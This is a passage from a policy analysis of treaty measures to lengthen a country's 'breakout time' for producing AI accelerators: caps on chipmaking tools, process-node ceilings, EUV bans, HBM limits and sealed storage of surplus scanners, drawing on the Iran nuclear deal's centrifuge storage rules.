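If each scanner processed 500 wafers an hour, T under the tool cap would fall to 10.0 months, and the cap would lose three quarters of its value even if no scanners were added. A cap on maximum possible output avoids this because it counts an upgrade as added capacity. Three scanners that each process 220 wafers an hour have the same capacity as two that each process 330, so a party at its cap with three of the slower scanners could upgrade two to the faster speed only if it gave up the third.

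Smaller improvements are harder to police. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites an industry analysis that links AI in fab operations to 3–5% higher equipment throughput in selected uses. It cautions that a local gain won't raise the fab's total output if it doesn't help the slowest tool. But if every tool did gain 5% a year for five years, T under the tool cap would fall from 15.1 months to 13.1. Inspectors could account for such gains by recalculating capacity every year from the fab's own production records. This would be burdensome, and a party that had quietly improved its process would have good reason to run below its best rate while inspectors measured it.

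Tools also wear out, so a treaty that banned replacements would slowly close the fabs it permits. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had to address a similar problem with warships. As Scher and colleagues note, its parties declared their capital ships and tonnage and agreed to notify one another when they replaced a vessel. A chip treaty could require similar notice and allow a new tool only when an old one of at least equal capacity is removed. If the manufacturer no longer sold the old model, the party would have to accept fewer of the new ones.

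A fab will usually want to test a new machine before giving up the old one, so for a time it has both. If the base-case fab replaced all its remaining tools at once, it would briefly have twice its permitted capacity, and a withdrawal then would give a T of 10.5 months. Staggering the replacements would keep the excess small. Inspectors would also need to know when an old tool stops counting. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats broken and surplus AI chips as functional until the technical body has certified their destruction. It has no equivalent rule for chipmaking tools, which is a serious omission because a scanner written off on paper may need only a repair.

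### Phone chips, memory and the cost of a cap

The strongest objection to capping installed tools is that a cap restricts permitted products as much as forbidden ones. The same scanners print both, so a treaty that exempted the tools used for phone chips would leave that capacity available for breakout. With a 100 mm² die and a 90% yield, each wafer in the base-case fab provides about 576 phone processors. Removing three quarters of the tools would therefore reduce the country's output by about 4.3 million phone processors a month, and would delay a breakout by 6.8 months if one were ever attempted. A worldwide cut of this kind would mostly affect products other than AI chips, because AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

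Governments have accepted deep cuts in weapons before. The Washington treaty made naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. But only the armed forces needed those weapons, whereas consumers and manufacturers would notice a shortage of processors within months. A worldwide cap would more plausibly freeze capacity near its present level, which would add little to breakout time where the fabs are already large. Deep cuts are more plausible for a country that has few fabs and can import its phone chips.

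Capping HBM capacity would disrupt civilian production less than capping logic capacity, because accelerators need HBM and phones don't. In the base case, a country that made 110,000 H100-class accelerators a month would use 8.8 million gigabytes of HBM a month. If its HBM plants could make no more than that, and it had no stock, T would be 15.1 months even with every logic tool still in place, including those in the phone fab. Neither of the proposals with production caps limits HBM capacity.

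Such a limit should apply to the machines that thin, stack and connect the memory dies, since a limit on whole memory fabs would also restrict the ordinary memory in every computer. The country could respond by designing accelerators with less HBM. If each had 40 gigabytes instead of 80, the country could make twice as many, and T would fall to 10.5 months, though the chips would be worse at training large models. Memory makers also use EUV scanners, so inspectors would still have to count the scanners in memory fabs. Otherwise, a party that had reached its limit on logic tools could install extra scanners in a memory fab and move them to a logic fab after it withdrew.

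## Ceilings on process node and bans on EUV lithography

A cap on tools limits how many wafers a country can process, but a treaty can also limit how much computing power comes out of each wafer. It could set a ceiling on the process node, the generation of chipmaking technology that a fab may use, or it could ban the EUV scanners that print the finest layers. Suppose that one of these provisions forces the base-case fab onto an older process. If each die then has a third of its former performance and half as many dies work, the fab's monthly output is worth about 73,000 of the original accelerators, a sixth of what it was:

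T = 6 + 1,000,000 / 73,333 = 6 + 13.6 = 19.6 months

Removing three quarters of the fab's tools gave only 15.1 months. But the calculation assumes that the country is still limited to the older process after it withdraws. An EUV ban can ensure this if the scanners are gone by then, but a ceiling alone can't, because it only restricts which process the engineers run. If the fab has kept its EUV scanners and five-nanometre recipes, the engineers can use them again, and T returns to 8.3 months plus any extra time the line needs to recover.

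### Node names and what could replace them

A treaty that simply prohibited "anything below seven nanometres" would invite arguments about what it covers. Chris Mack, a lithography expert and co-founder of the semiconductor firm Fractilia, says in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that such labels "almost have no meaning". Manufacturers can also leave the number out of a process's name, as SMIC does by calling the successors to its 14-nanometre process N+1, N+2 and N+3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026).

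*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) classes SMIC's N+3 as a third-generation seven-nanometre process, based on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor. Tom's Hardware describes it as close to five-nanometre density, while TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds it significantly less scaled than the five-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Because these classifications differ, SMIC could argue for whichever node name the treaty allowed.

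Measurements of the chip itself are harder to dispute, but the ranking of processes depends on which measurement is used. Most of the figures below come from Ahmad and Wagner's teardown. Their density figure for Intel's process is approximate and applies to the faster, less compact circuits that Intel's shipped chips rely on heavily. The transistor type for that process comes from Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*.

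| Process | Transistors per mm² | Smallest metal pitch | Transistor type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 113 million | 32.5 nm | Fin |
| TSMC N6 | 108 million | about 40 nm | Fin |
| Intel 18A | about 164 million | 36 nm in shipped chips | Gate-all-around |

Metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next in a chip's finest wiring. The OECD notes that feature size usually means half this distance, which would make N+3 a 16 nm process and Intel's process an 18 nm one. A treaty that required a metal pitch of at least 34 nm would forbid N+3 but allow Intel's shipped chips, which fit over 40% more transistors than N+3 into the same area. Intel can space its wires more widely because it delivers power from the back of the wafer. Ahmad and Wagner think a future SMIC process could do the same, widening the pitch to about 34 nm while raising density to 164 million transistors per mm². A limit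 on gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, would work no better, since N+3 and N6 both have a gate pitch of 57 nm.

Transistor density is closer to what the other parties care about. Ahmad and Wagner measure it with the Bohr metric, a weighted average of the densities of two standard circuits, with 60% on a simple logic gate and 40% on a flip-flop, which stores one bit. Foundries often offer both compact and fast versions of these circuits, so a treaty would have to apply the limit to the most compact version.

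The ceiling would also need a rule for stacked chips. Huawei plans to split a circuit across several dies bonded face to face. It projects a density of 295 million transistors per mm² by 2031, a figure that counts every layer within the package's footprint. If inspectors counted each layer separately, Huawei could stay under the limit and still build the stack.

Transistor type is the easiest of these to check. A cross-section under an electron microscope shows whether a transistor is flat (planar) or has an upright fin. But there are only a few types, so a treaty could set the limit at only a few points. A ban on gate-all-around transistors would still allow N+3. Also banning fins would end phone-processor production in the base-case fab. For memory, inspectors could calculate bit density by dividing a die's capacity by its area. In the same teardown, Ahmad and Wagner found memory from CXMT,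 a Chinese manufacturer, with a density of about 0.3 gibibits per mm².

### The American thresholds

American rules combine several of these measures. The export controls of October 2022 treated a logic chip as advanced if it had non-planar transistors, such as those with fins, or came from a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, so a manufacturer could not escape the controls by renaming a process that used fins. A separate regulation for recipients of American chip subsidies exempts older chips from its main restrictions. According to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, older logic chips are those of the 28-nanometre generation or earlier, with planar transistors and a gate length of at least 28 nanometres. Older DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built, has a half-pitch above 18 nanometres, and older flash memory has fewer than 128 layers.

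Thresholds like these need updating. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which writes US export rules, added controls on HBM and on more chipmaking equipment. The same rule changed the definition of advanced DRAM to account for stacking and other ways of increasing density, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The United States could make these changes alone, but under a treaty the country whose fab lost its exemption would have a say, so the thresholds would be better in a technical annex with an agreed procedure for updating it.

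The American controls are also a limited model because they deny equipment to fabs that American inspectors never enter. But they do test an EUV ban in practice. ASML has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, as Potkin reports in *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, yet SMIC makes accelerator dies.

### How DUV scanners make seven-nanometre chips

The most capable DUV scanners project light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a thin layer of water, which lets them print finer patterns. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, give 13.5 nm as the wavelength of EUV. The finest pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure is approximately:

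pitch = 2 × k × wavelength / NA

The numerical aperture, NA, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and is 1.35 for these immersion scanners. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. With a practical value of 0.28, the formula gives a pitch of 80 nm. The finest wires in N+3 have a pitch about 40% of that.

Engineers can divide a dense pattern between several photomasks, printing one set of lines and then another in the gaps. Every exposure must then line up with the last. For the most regular patterns, they can instead create extra lines without another exposure:

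1. The scanner prints widely spaced lines, and an etching machine cuts them into a temporary layer.
2. Another machine coats the lines with a thin film that also covers their sides.
3. An etching machine strips the film from the flat surfaces and leaves a narrow wall on each side of every line.
4. A further etch removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line, so the pitch is half what it was.
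5. The engineers can repeat the coating and etching, with the walls serving as the lines, to halve the pitch again.
6. The scanner prints additional masks to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap, and an etching machine transfers the result into the layer below.

Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the fins in its N+3 process by printing lines 128 nm apart and halving the pitch twice, to 32 nm. The finest wiring also needs its pitch halved twice, and the next two layers need theirs halved once.

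According to Mack, three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and one EUV exposure is cheaper than four immersion exposures. Small alignment errors also accumulate across multiple exposures. Designers can leave more room around each feature to allow for these errors, but this makes the dies larger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

Extra exposures also take time and occupy scanners. Suppose the base-case fab replaces 20 EUV exposures per wafer with 60 DUV ones. At ECIA's 1 to 1.5 days per patterned layer, the additional 40 passes would add 40 to 60 days to d. If each wafer already needed 60 DUV exposures for its other layers, the work per wafer would double and the DUV scanners could process only half as many wafers. Halving R in the opening example gives a T of 33.3 months, before counting the extra processing time. A country could avoid the lost throughput by installing more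 DUV scanners in advance, unless the treaty also capped them.

Mack doubts that three- or two-nanometre chips would be economically viable without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's five-nanometre one using DUV alone, though it would be harder to develop than N+3 and have less margin for error. Neither assessment rules out production at a loss, which a government that breaks out of a treaty may be willing to fund. An EUV ban therefore makes the newest processes unlikely and five-nanometre density expensive, but it doesn't prevent seven-nanometre accelerators. It restricts memory production even less. Micron developed a competitive generation of DRAM using only DUV, and Morgan Stanley's analysts believe CXMT could use the same generation for HBM3e, a recent type of HBM.

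### SMIC's output and yield

Public estimates of SMIC's yields are rough and mostly second-hand. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relies on a snippet of a bank report posted on social media. It gives an expected yield of 30% for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025, with 7,000 wafers a month, mostly for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Wccftech's *Mizuho* reports that another bank also estimated about 30%. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that the yield was about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

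SMIC's total capacity is much larger than its Ascend production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at seven nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei shares this capacity with many other companies, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Epoch AI notes that many of the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly came from TSMC, so counts of finished accelerators are a poor guide to what SMIC can make.

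In an emergency, this capacity could produce the equivalent of an estimated 430,000 H100s a month, close to the base-case rate of 440,000. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer. At a 30% yield, 45,000 wafers a month would provide 1.08 million good dies, enough for 540,000 accelerators. Wccftech puts the chip's performance at 800 trillion operations a second, about 80% of an H100's.

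China doesn't produce close to this number, partly because HBM is scarce and partly because SMIC has other customers. But if memory and packaging kept pace, a country without EUV could match the base-case fab by using 4.5 times as many wafers. An EUV ban without a cap on wafer capacity can therefore lose its effect as the country builds more fabs. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is already licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction. Morgan Stanley expects China to make 70% of its AI chips itself by 2030, up from 42% in 2025, partly because of new advanced capacity.

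### Is a sixfold reduction realistic?

The opening example assumed that the older process would give a third of the performance per die and half the yield. Both assumptions are slightly low for the 910C, which has about 40% of an H100's performance per die and 24 good dies per wafer, compared with 44 in the base case. If the base-case fab made the 910C, its monthly output would be equivalent to 96,000 H100s and T would be 16.4 months.

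A designer who knows that yields are poor can reduce the loss by using smaller dies. Huawei shrank the two dies in the Ascend 950 from about 665 mm² each to about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. In a simple model of random defects, a 30% yield on the larger die implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 48% of the smaller dies would work, giving 69 working dies per wafer. If performance per square millimetre stayed the same, each wafer would provide about 70% more computing power than with the larger dies.

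| Product of the base-case fab | Good dies per wafer | Monthly output in H100s | T in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100-class die on the five-nanometre process | 44 | 440,000 | 8.3 |
| Opening example | 22 | 73,000 | 19.6 |
| Two 665 mm² dies, 20% yield | 16 | 64,000 | 21.6 |
| Two 665 mm² dies, 30% yield | 24 | 96,000 | 16.4 |
| Two 400 mm² dies, same defect rate as the row above | 69 | 167,000 | 12.0 |

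The older process adds between 3.7 and 13.3 months, and much of that range depends on choices designers can make after withdrawal. With smaller dies, the fab would need almost 350,000 packages a month instead of 120,000, which may be more than the country's packaging plants can handle. The comparison may also make SMIC's process look better than it is, since some of the 910C's performance may come from TSMC's better process.

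Chips made on older processes are also less power-efficient, though the teardown's only direct evidence comes from phone chips. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster on integer calculations than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap to Huawei's core designs as well as the process, so the same gap can't be assumed for accelerators. Less efficient chips wouldn't lengthen T, but they would need more electricity once installed.

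### What inspectors can see

An EUV scanner is hard to overlook. ASML's most advanced models are about the size of a school bus, weigh 180 tons and, according to Potkin, cost around $250 million. Inspectors who know the building can find out in a day whether it contains one. The notes to the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring these machines as a key input to chip production.

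A node ceiling is much harder to verify than a ban on EUV lithography. Inspectors could take samples from the production line and measure them. Ahmad and Wagner did this with one phone processor, but they measured only a handful of cuts through features a few nanometres wide, and they treat the absolute numbers as approximate. Samples would show which process the fab had used, though perhaps not the finest one it could run. To determine the finest process, inspectors would need recipes, photomask designs and test results, which are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

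Measuring a chip also cannot replace inspecting the tools. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double patterning from quadruple patterning, but they did not try to identify which layers had used EUV. A density limit of 110 million transistors per mm² would forbid N+3, which uses no EUV, and allow N6, which does. Yet the fab that runs N6 is the greater breakout risk, because it has the scanners for a finer process.

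A ceiling still adds to a tool ban because it can stop engineers from perfecting a finer process while the treaty is in force. SMIC was shipping N+1 chips by mid-2022, and N+3 reached the market in late 2025. A country that had never taken those steps would have to start them after withdrawing, though it would probably move faster. But this works only if the treaty bans the relevant research as well as production, and pilot runs of a few wafers are easy to hide in a busy fab.

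### When ASML is no longer the only supplier

An EUV ban is easiest to enforce while one Dutch company, ASML, supplies every scanner. In December 2025, Potkin reported for Reuters that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. The team, including former ASML engineers, completed it in early 2025. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

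These dates come from anonymous sources, and there are good reasons to doubt them. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but chips made with the technology were not commercially available until 2019. The Chinese team has struggled to obtain precise enough optics. But it knows that such a machine can work, and it has salvaged components from older ASML scanners and bought others second-hand.

Later announcements concern light sources, which are only one part of a scanner. In autumn 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex showed a source with a claimed output of more than 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, and Korean specialists doubt that China will have a viable scanner within a decade, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. If throughput fell in proportion to power, a scanner that processes 220 wafers an hour with a 600-watt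 source would process five or six with Langdao's. The base-case fab would then need about sixty such scanners instead of two. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that the company measured the power at the plasma, before the mirrors absorb some of it, so throughput may be even lower.

In November, a competitor, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million. Its chief executive says its prototype can already help find defects in chips and develop light-sensitive coatings, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian-language news report. These peaceful uses would complicate a ban on every EUV light source, but a ban on only complete scanners would let a party develop most of the parts.

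China is further along with DUV. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identifies the company as Aishengna, which planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* reports that some critical parts still come from Japan and that the AI Futures Project had forecast commercial-scale production for the mid-2030s.

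Analysts at JP Morgan warn that a manufacturer able to make a handful of scanners may not be able to make ones that work reliably in high-volume production. If the scanners did work reliably, 20 of them could support about 15,000 wafers a month, one and a half times the output of the base-case fab, assuming 150 wafers an hour, 84% uptime and 120 exposures per wafer.

Once a country can make its own EUV scanners, ASML's delivery records no longer show how many it owns. A treaty would need to ban making the scanners as well as buying and using them, and inspectors would need access to toolmakers, optics workshops and the second-hand trade. The Shenzhen project shows how difficult enforcement could be, since its staff worked under false names and China never announced the machine. Such a ban would be easier to agree on before the prototype makes usable chips, because China would be giving up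 a research project rather than a working source of chips.

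## Moving surplus tools into sealed storage

A treaty that caps installed tools must also settle what happens to the machines above the cap. Their owner won't want to scrap equipment that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the other parties won't want it left in the cleanroom. Sealed storage is a compromise in which technicians move the surplus machines from the fab to a store, where inspectors keep them intact under seals and cameras. The owner keeps its property, but a government that withdraws from the treaty must spend time reinstalling the machines. The best-known precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA).

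### Iran's surplus centrifuges

A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. In 2015 Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed. Most were slow first-generation IR-1s, but about 1,000 were IR-2ms, each able to do the work of three to five IR-1s. According to the Arms Control Association (2021), that year's nuclear agreement cut the total to 6,104 IR-1s. Of these, 5,060 could enrich uranium at Natanz, the main plant. The other 1,044 stayed at Fordow, an underground site where the agreement banned enrichment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the number of machines removed at more than 13,000.

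EEAS's *Annex I*, the agreement's technical annex as published by the European Union's diplomatic service, sets the rules for storing surplus centrifuges. Iran had to remove the centrifuges and related equipment, including the pipes that carried the uranium gas, valves, pressure sensors and the inverters that supplied the motors. At Fordow, it also had to remove electrical cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps. Everything went into Hall B of the Natanz plant, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could monitor it continuously for 15 years. Iran could take out an IR-1 only to replace a failed or damaged machine of the same type, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure.

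The stored centrifuges also served as spares, so Iran had no reason to make more IR-1s. It could resume production only if its stock of spares fell to 500, and then only to keep it at that level. The pause in production helped the inspectors because a centrifuge factory can supply a secret plant as easily as a declared one.

Iran finished the removal within six months of the agreement. The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that all the surplus machines and their infrastructure were in monitored storage, according to Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*. The agency expected checks on all of Iran's commitments under the deal, and the wider inspections that came with it, to cost €9.2 million a year, less than a twentieth of the price of one advanced EUV scanner.

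Iran gave up less production than these numbers suggest. Only about 9,900 of the installed centrifuges were enriching uranium, according to *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, so roughly two thirds of the machines that went into storage had been idle.

### From two or three months to twelve

Storage reduced Iran's rate of enrichment, R in the breakout formula. Another limit restricted S by allowing Iran to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Iran also could not enrich uranium beyond 3.67%, which stopped it from doing most of the work in advance, because enriching to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA’s Nuclear Limits* (2021).

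A rough calculation supports the one-year estimate. Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units, and American officials estimated that each IR-1 produced 0.9 to 1.0 units a year. The 5,060 permitted machines would therefore need 12 to 13 months. This calculation leaves out the permitted uranium stock, which would save some time, and the inefficiency of Iran's piping for making weapons-grade uranium, which would add some.

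David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, gave estimates to the US Senate that show how much the limits depended on each other. The first three rows below come from *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal* (Albright, 2014), and the last comes from *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (Albright, 2015).

| IR-1 centrifuges | Stock of low-enriched uranium | Breakout time |
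|---|---|---|
| About 18,000 | Large | About 2 months |
| About 10,000 | Large | About 3 months |
| About 2,000 | Large | 12 months |
| About 6,000 | 300 kg | 12 to 14 months |

Removing 8,000 centrifuges added only about a month to Iran's breakout time while its stock of low-enriched uranium was large. About 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride was enough for one bomb. With less than that, Iran would have had to start partly from natural uranium, which would have tied up many of its centrifuges. A chip treaty that sealed lithography scanners but let a party stockpile AI accelerators would add just as little time.

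Some analysts calculated shorter breakout times than the American estimate of twelve months. Heinonen and Henderson calculated seven or eight months, using a higher output for the IR-1 that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had claimed. Albright agreed with the American estimate only if Iran could not use its remaining uranium enriched to nearly 20%. He estimated 10 to 11 months if Iran recovered about 50 kg of this uranium as hexafluoride.

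### The case for destroying the surplus

Albright told the Senate in 2014 that centrifuges above the limit "should ideally be destroyed", because Iran could reinstall them and cut its breakout time to far less than a year. Negotiators hoped that reinstalling them would take six to twelve months, but he doubted this. His institute had looked for ways to disable a centrifuge plant without destroying equipment, and it concluded that Iran could probably reverse all of these measures, including the removal of pipes, in under six months of diligent work. Nobody had tested such measures on a centrifuge plant, but at Yongbyon, North Korea's plutonium site, engineers had undone several similar steps faster than expected.

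By June 2015 Albright was most concerned about the IR-2m centrifuges. He thought Iran could reinstall about 1,000 of them, along with some IR-1s, in several months. The IR-2ms alone could do the work of 3,000 to 5,000 IR-1s, which might almost double the permitted capacity. If they were running again after four months and exactly doubled that capacity, Iran would finish twelve months' work in eight.

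Albright also warned that Iran might put the machines back without openly trying to build a bomb. It could accuse the United States of breaking its promises, reinstall the centrifuges in retaliation, and insist that its programme was still peaceful. Other governments would then find it hard to agree on a response. Iranian officials later said they were ready to reinstall dismantled centrifuges quickly if the other side broke its commitments, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran’s Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*.

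As a fallback, Albright proposed combining storage with selective destruction. Iran would destroy certain valves and measuring instruments, many of which it had imported illegally, and keep only as many spare centrifuges as its breakage rate justified. The Tower reported that Alan Kuperman, another critic of the deal, objected to leaving 14,000 surplus machines in Iran instead of destroying or exporting them.

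The best argument for storage is that the IAEA would immediately notice anyone removing the machines. The Arms Control Association makes this argument about the advanced centrifuges that Iran later installed, and thought Iran could dismantle and store them fairly easily. But early detection does not slow the engineers reinstalling the machines, so this only partly answers Albright's objection. Storage may also be easier to negotiate, since a state that fears the other side will cheat has less to lose if it can recover its machines. By late 2014, according to Albright, the negotiators already appeared to be aiming for storage instead of destruction.

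### What happened to the twelve months

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits a year later. By December 2020 breakout time had fallen to about three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association, close to where it had been before the deal.

Machines coming back from storage probably explain little of that drop in breakout time. In November 2020 Iran had about 3,600 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, twelve times the limit. In January 2021 it had only 348 IR-2m machines enriching in the main hall at Natanz. Albright's figures suggest that 6,000 IR-1s with a large stock would already need well under a year to break out, so the stock alone could account for most of the drop.

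The following months gave better evidence of how quickly Iran could bring centrifuges back. A December 2020 law required its atomic energy organisation to install and operate 1,000 IR-2m machines within three months. That deadline is consistent with Albright's estimate of several months, though it doesn't prove that engineers could meet it.

Iran was also building better centrifuges. In a later study, Albright's institute concluded that a revived agreement would not restore a twelve-month breakout time unless Iran took extra steps, such as destroying its advanced machines instead of storing them, according to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*. Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran’s Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, similarly estimated that even if Iran again stored the surplus, breakout would take 6.5 months with the centrifuges it already had and 4.8 months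 with those it planned to build. Storage adds less time as the stored machines improve, because a country needs to reinstall fewer of them.

Iran eventually had more centrifuges installed than before the deal. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) counts almost 22,000 when military attacks in 2025 destroyed or disabled all of them.

### Sealing a scanner

A chip treaty could borrow most of the rules used at Natanz, but a scanner is much harder to pack away than a centrifuge. A scanner combines a light source, projection optics and separate stages that move the photomask and the wafer. It also connects to a machine that coats and develops the wafers, and to supplies of power, cooling water and clean gas. An EUV scanner needs vacuum pumps too, because air absorbs the light. Technicians would have to disconnect all of this, drain and dry the water lines, lock the moving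 stages and pack the parts separately.

The treaty should list the scanner's pumps, cabling and floor mounts as carefully as EEAS's annex lists pipes and valves, because the scanner can return sooner if those parts stay in the cleanroom. At Fordow, Iran had to remove even the blocks that held the centrifuges. A fab could slow reinstallation further by filling the empty space with other equipment, such as machines for an older process.

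Storing some modules elsewhere would prevent a government from recovering complete scanners by seizing a single building. The projection optics are a good choice to store separately because very few companies can make them. However, removing them adds to the work of realigning the scanner, and the owner may reasonably fear damage in transit.

Inspectors would also need to confirm that the crates' contents match their labels. Under the JCPOA, inspectors could count and number every rotor tube and bellows, which are important centrifuge parts. For scanners, they could record the serial numbers of the main modules and compare them with the manufacturer's delivery records. Otherwise a fab could pack a worn-out light source and keep the good one. Better still, inspectors could watch the scanner print test wafers before anyone dismantles it, then stay with the parts until the crates are sealed.

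A seal shows whether someone has opened a container. One common electronic type passes light through a fibre-optic cable threaded around the lid or door, and records the time if anyone breaks the loop. Iran allowed electronic seals that reported their status to inspectors within its nuclear sites. Under a chip treaty, the seals should also report abroad, since a government that breaks out will probably expel the inspectors. Cameras covering the crates and exits would help distinguish a faulty seal from a theft.

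A sealed scanner should be among the easier things to monitor, because it is a declared object in a known place. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems for verifying nuclear agreements. A weaker, earlier system did fail repeatedly, but what it missed were secret facilities, because it concentrated on declared ones.

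Keeping a stored scanner in working order is difficult. Moisture and airborne chemicals can spoil its optics, and temperature changes can disturb its alignment. The storage site would need filtered air, steady temperature and humidity, dry gas around the optics, and backup power. Inspectors should record the conditions continuously and share the data with the owner. Otherwise, the owner could blame the treaty body for a scanner that was already broken, or another party could ruin the tools by letting the air conditioning fail.

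Technicians would have to visit occasionally, and the treaty should limit them to preserving the equipment. If they could start up the scanners every year, they would find and fix faults that would otherwise delay reinstallation.

The rules for replacing a scanner could follow those for the IR-1:

1. The fab reports a failure, and inspectors confirm that the scanner cannot run.
2. The treaty body checks that the stored replacement has no greater capacity.
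3. Technicians remove the failed scanner, and inspectors seal it in the store.
4. Inspectors release the replacement and record where each module goes.
5. The fab installs the replacement, and inspectors watch its first test wafers.

This order keeps the fab within its cap at every step, but it could leave the fab without a scanner for months. The fab would therefore prefer to replace individual modules. The treaty could allow this if every failed module went into the store before its replacement came out. Without that condition, a fab could gradually collect enough parts for an extra scanner.

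### How much time storage adds

Suppose inspectors seal three quarters of the base-case fab's tools. On the day the government decides to break out, it seizes them. Engineers need nine months to reinstall and requalify them, then four more to process and package the first chips. Meanwhile the remaining quarter of the tools starts producing after the usual six months, at 110,000 accelerators a month. By month 13 it has made 770,000. The whole fab then makes the rest at 440,000 a month:

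T = 13 + (1,000,000 − 7 × 110,000) / 440,000 = 13 + 0.5 = 13.5 months

With no tools removed, T was 8.3 months, so storage adds just over five. If the tools could never return, T would be 15.1.

There is a shortcut for calculating the gain, which works as long as the country still needs accelerators when the sealed tools start to produce them. It is the sealed share multiplied by the additional wait for those tools' first chips:

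0.75 × (13 − 6) = 5.25 months

This gain is the same for larger breakout quantities. If Q is three million, storage raises T from 12.8 months to 18.1. If Q is below 770,000, the remaining quarter of the tools produces that quantity before the sealed tools produce anything, so storage delays breakout as much as permanent removal would.

The nine months are an assumption, because no treaty has sealed a scanner and nobody has measured how long one takes to return to service. The closest comparison so far is TSMC's plan to refit part of a fab within a year. TSMC could expect help from its suppliers, which would shorten the work, but it was also installing more capacity than the base-case fab has, which would lengthen it. The table shows how much the results depend on the nine-month assumption.

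| Months to reinstall and requalify the tools | T in months |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 8.3 |
| 3 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 11.3 |
| 9 | 13.5 |
| 12 | 15.1 |

The first two months of reinstallation don't lengthen breakout, because engineers need that long anyway to make photomasks and qualify the line for the new product. Extending reinstallation beyond about eleven months doesn't lengthen breakout further, because the rest of the fab will have made a million accelerators by then.

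DUV scanners would probably return to service sooner than EUV scanners, which have vacuum systems and a more complicated light source. EUV scanners are therefore better to seal, but the base-case fab has only two. Sealing one would halve the fab's output and raise T to 10.5 months. Sealing both would raise T to 15.3 months, unless the engineers fell back on DUV alone. It would also stop the fab from making phone processors on its five-nanometre process.

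The calculation also assumes that all the tools return together. If a third of them are running again after three months, another third after six and the last third after nine, and each batch contains the right mix of machines, T is only 10.7 months. A treaty therefore needs to delay the first batch as well as the last. It could require one essential module from every scanner to be stored at a distant site, so that no scanner is complete until its module has been retrieved.

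Storage also reduces how much of a breakout a government can hide by preparing in secret. In the base case, secret preparation could hide the first two months. With three quarters of the tools under seal, a breakout would take 13.5 months and the other parties would see 13.0 of them, because the government can prepare photomasks in secret but can't begin reinstalling sealed machines without breaking the seals.

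### Where to keep the tools

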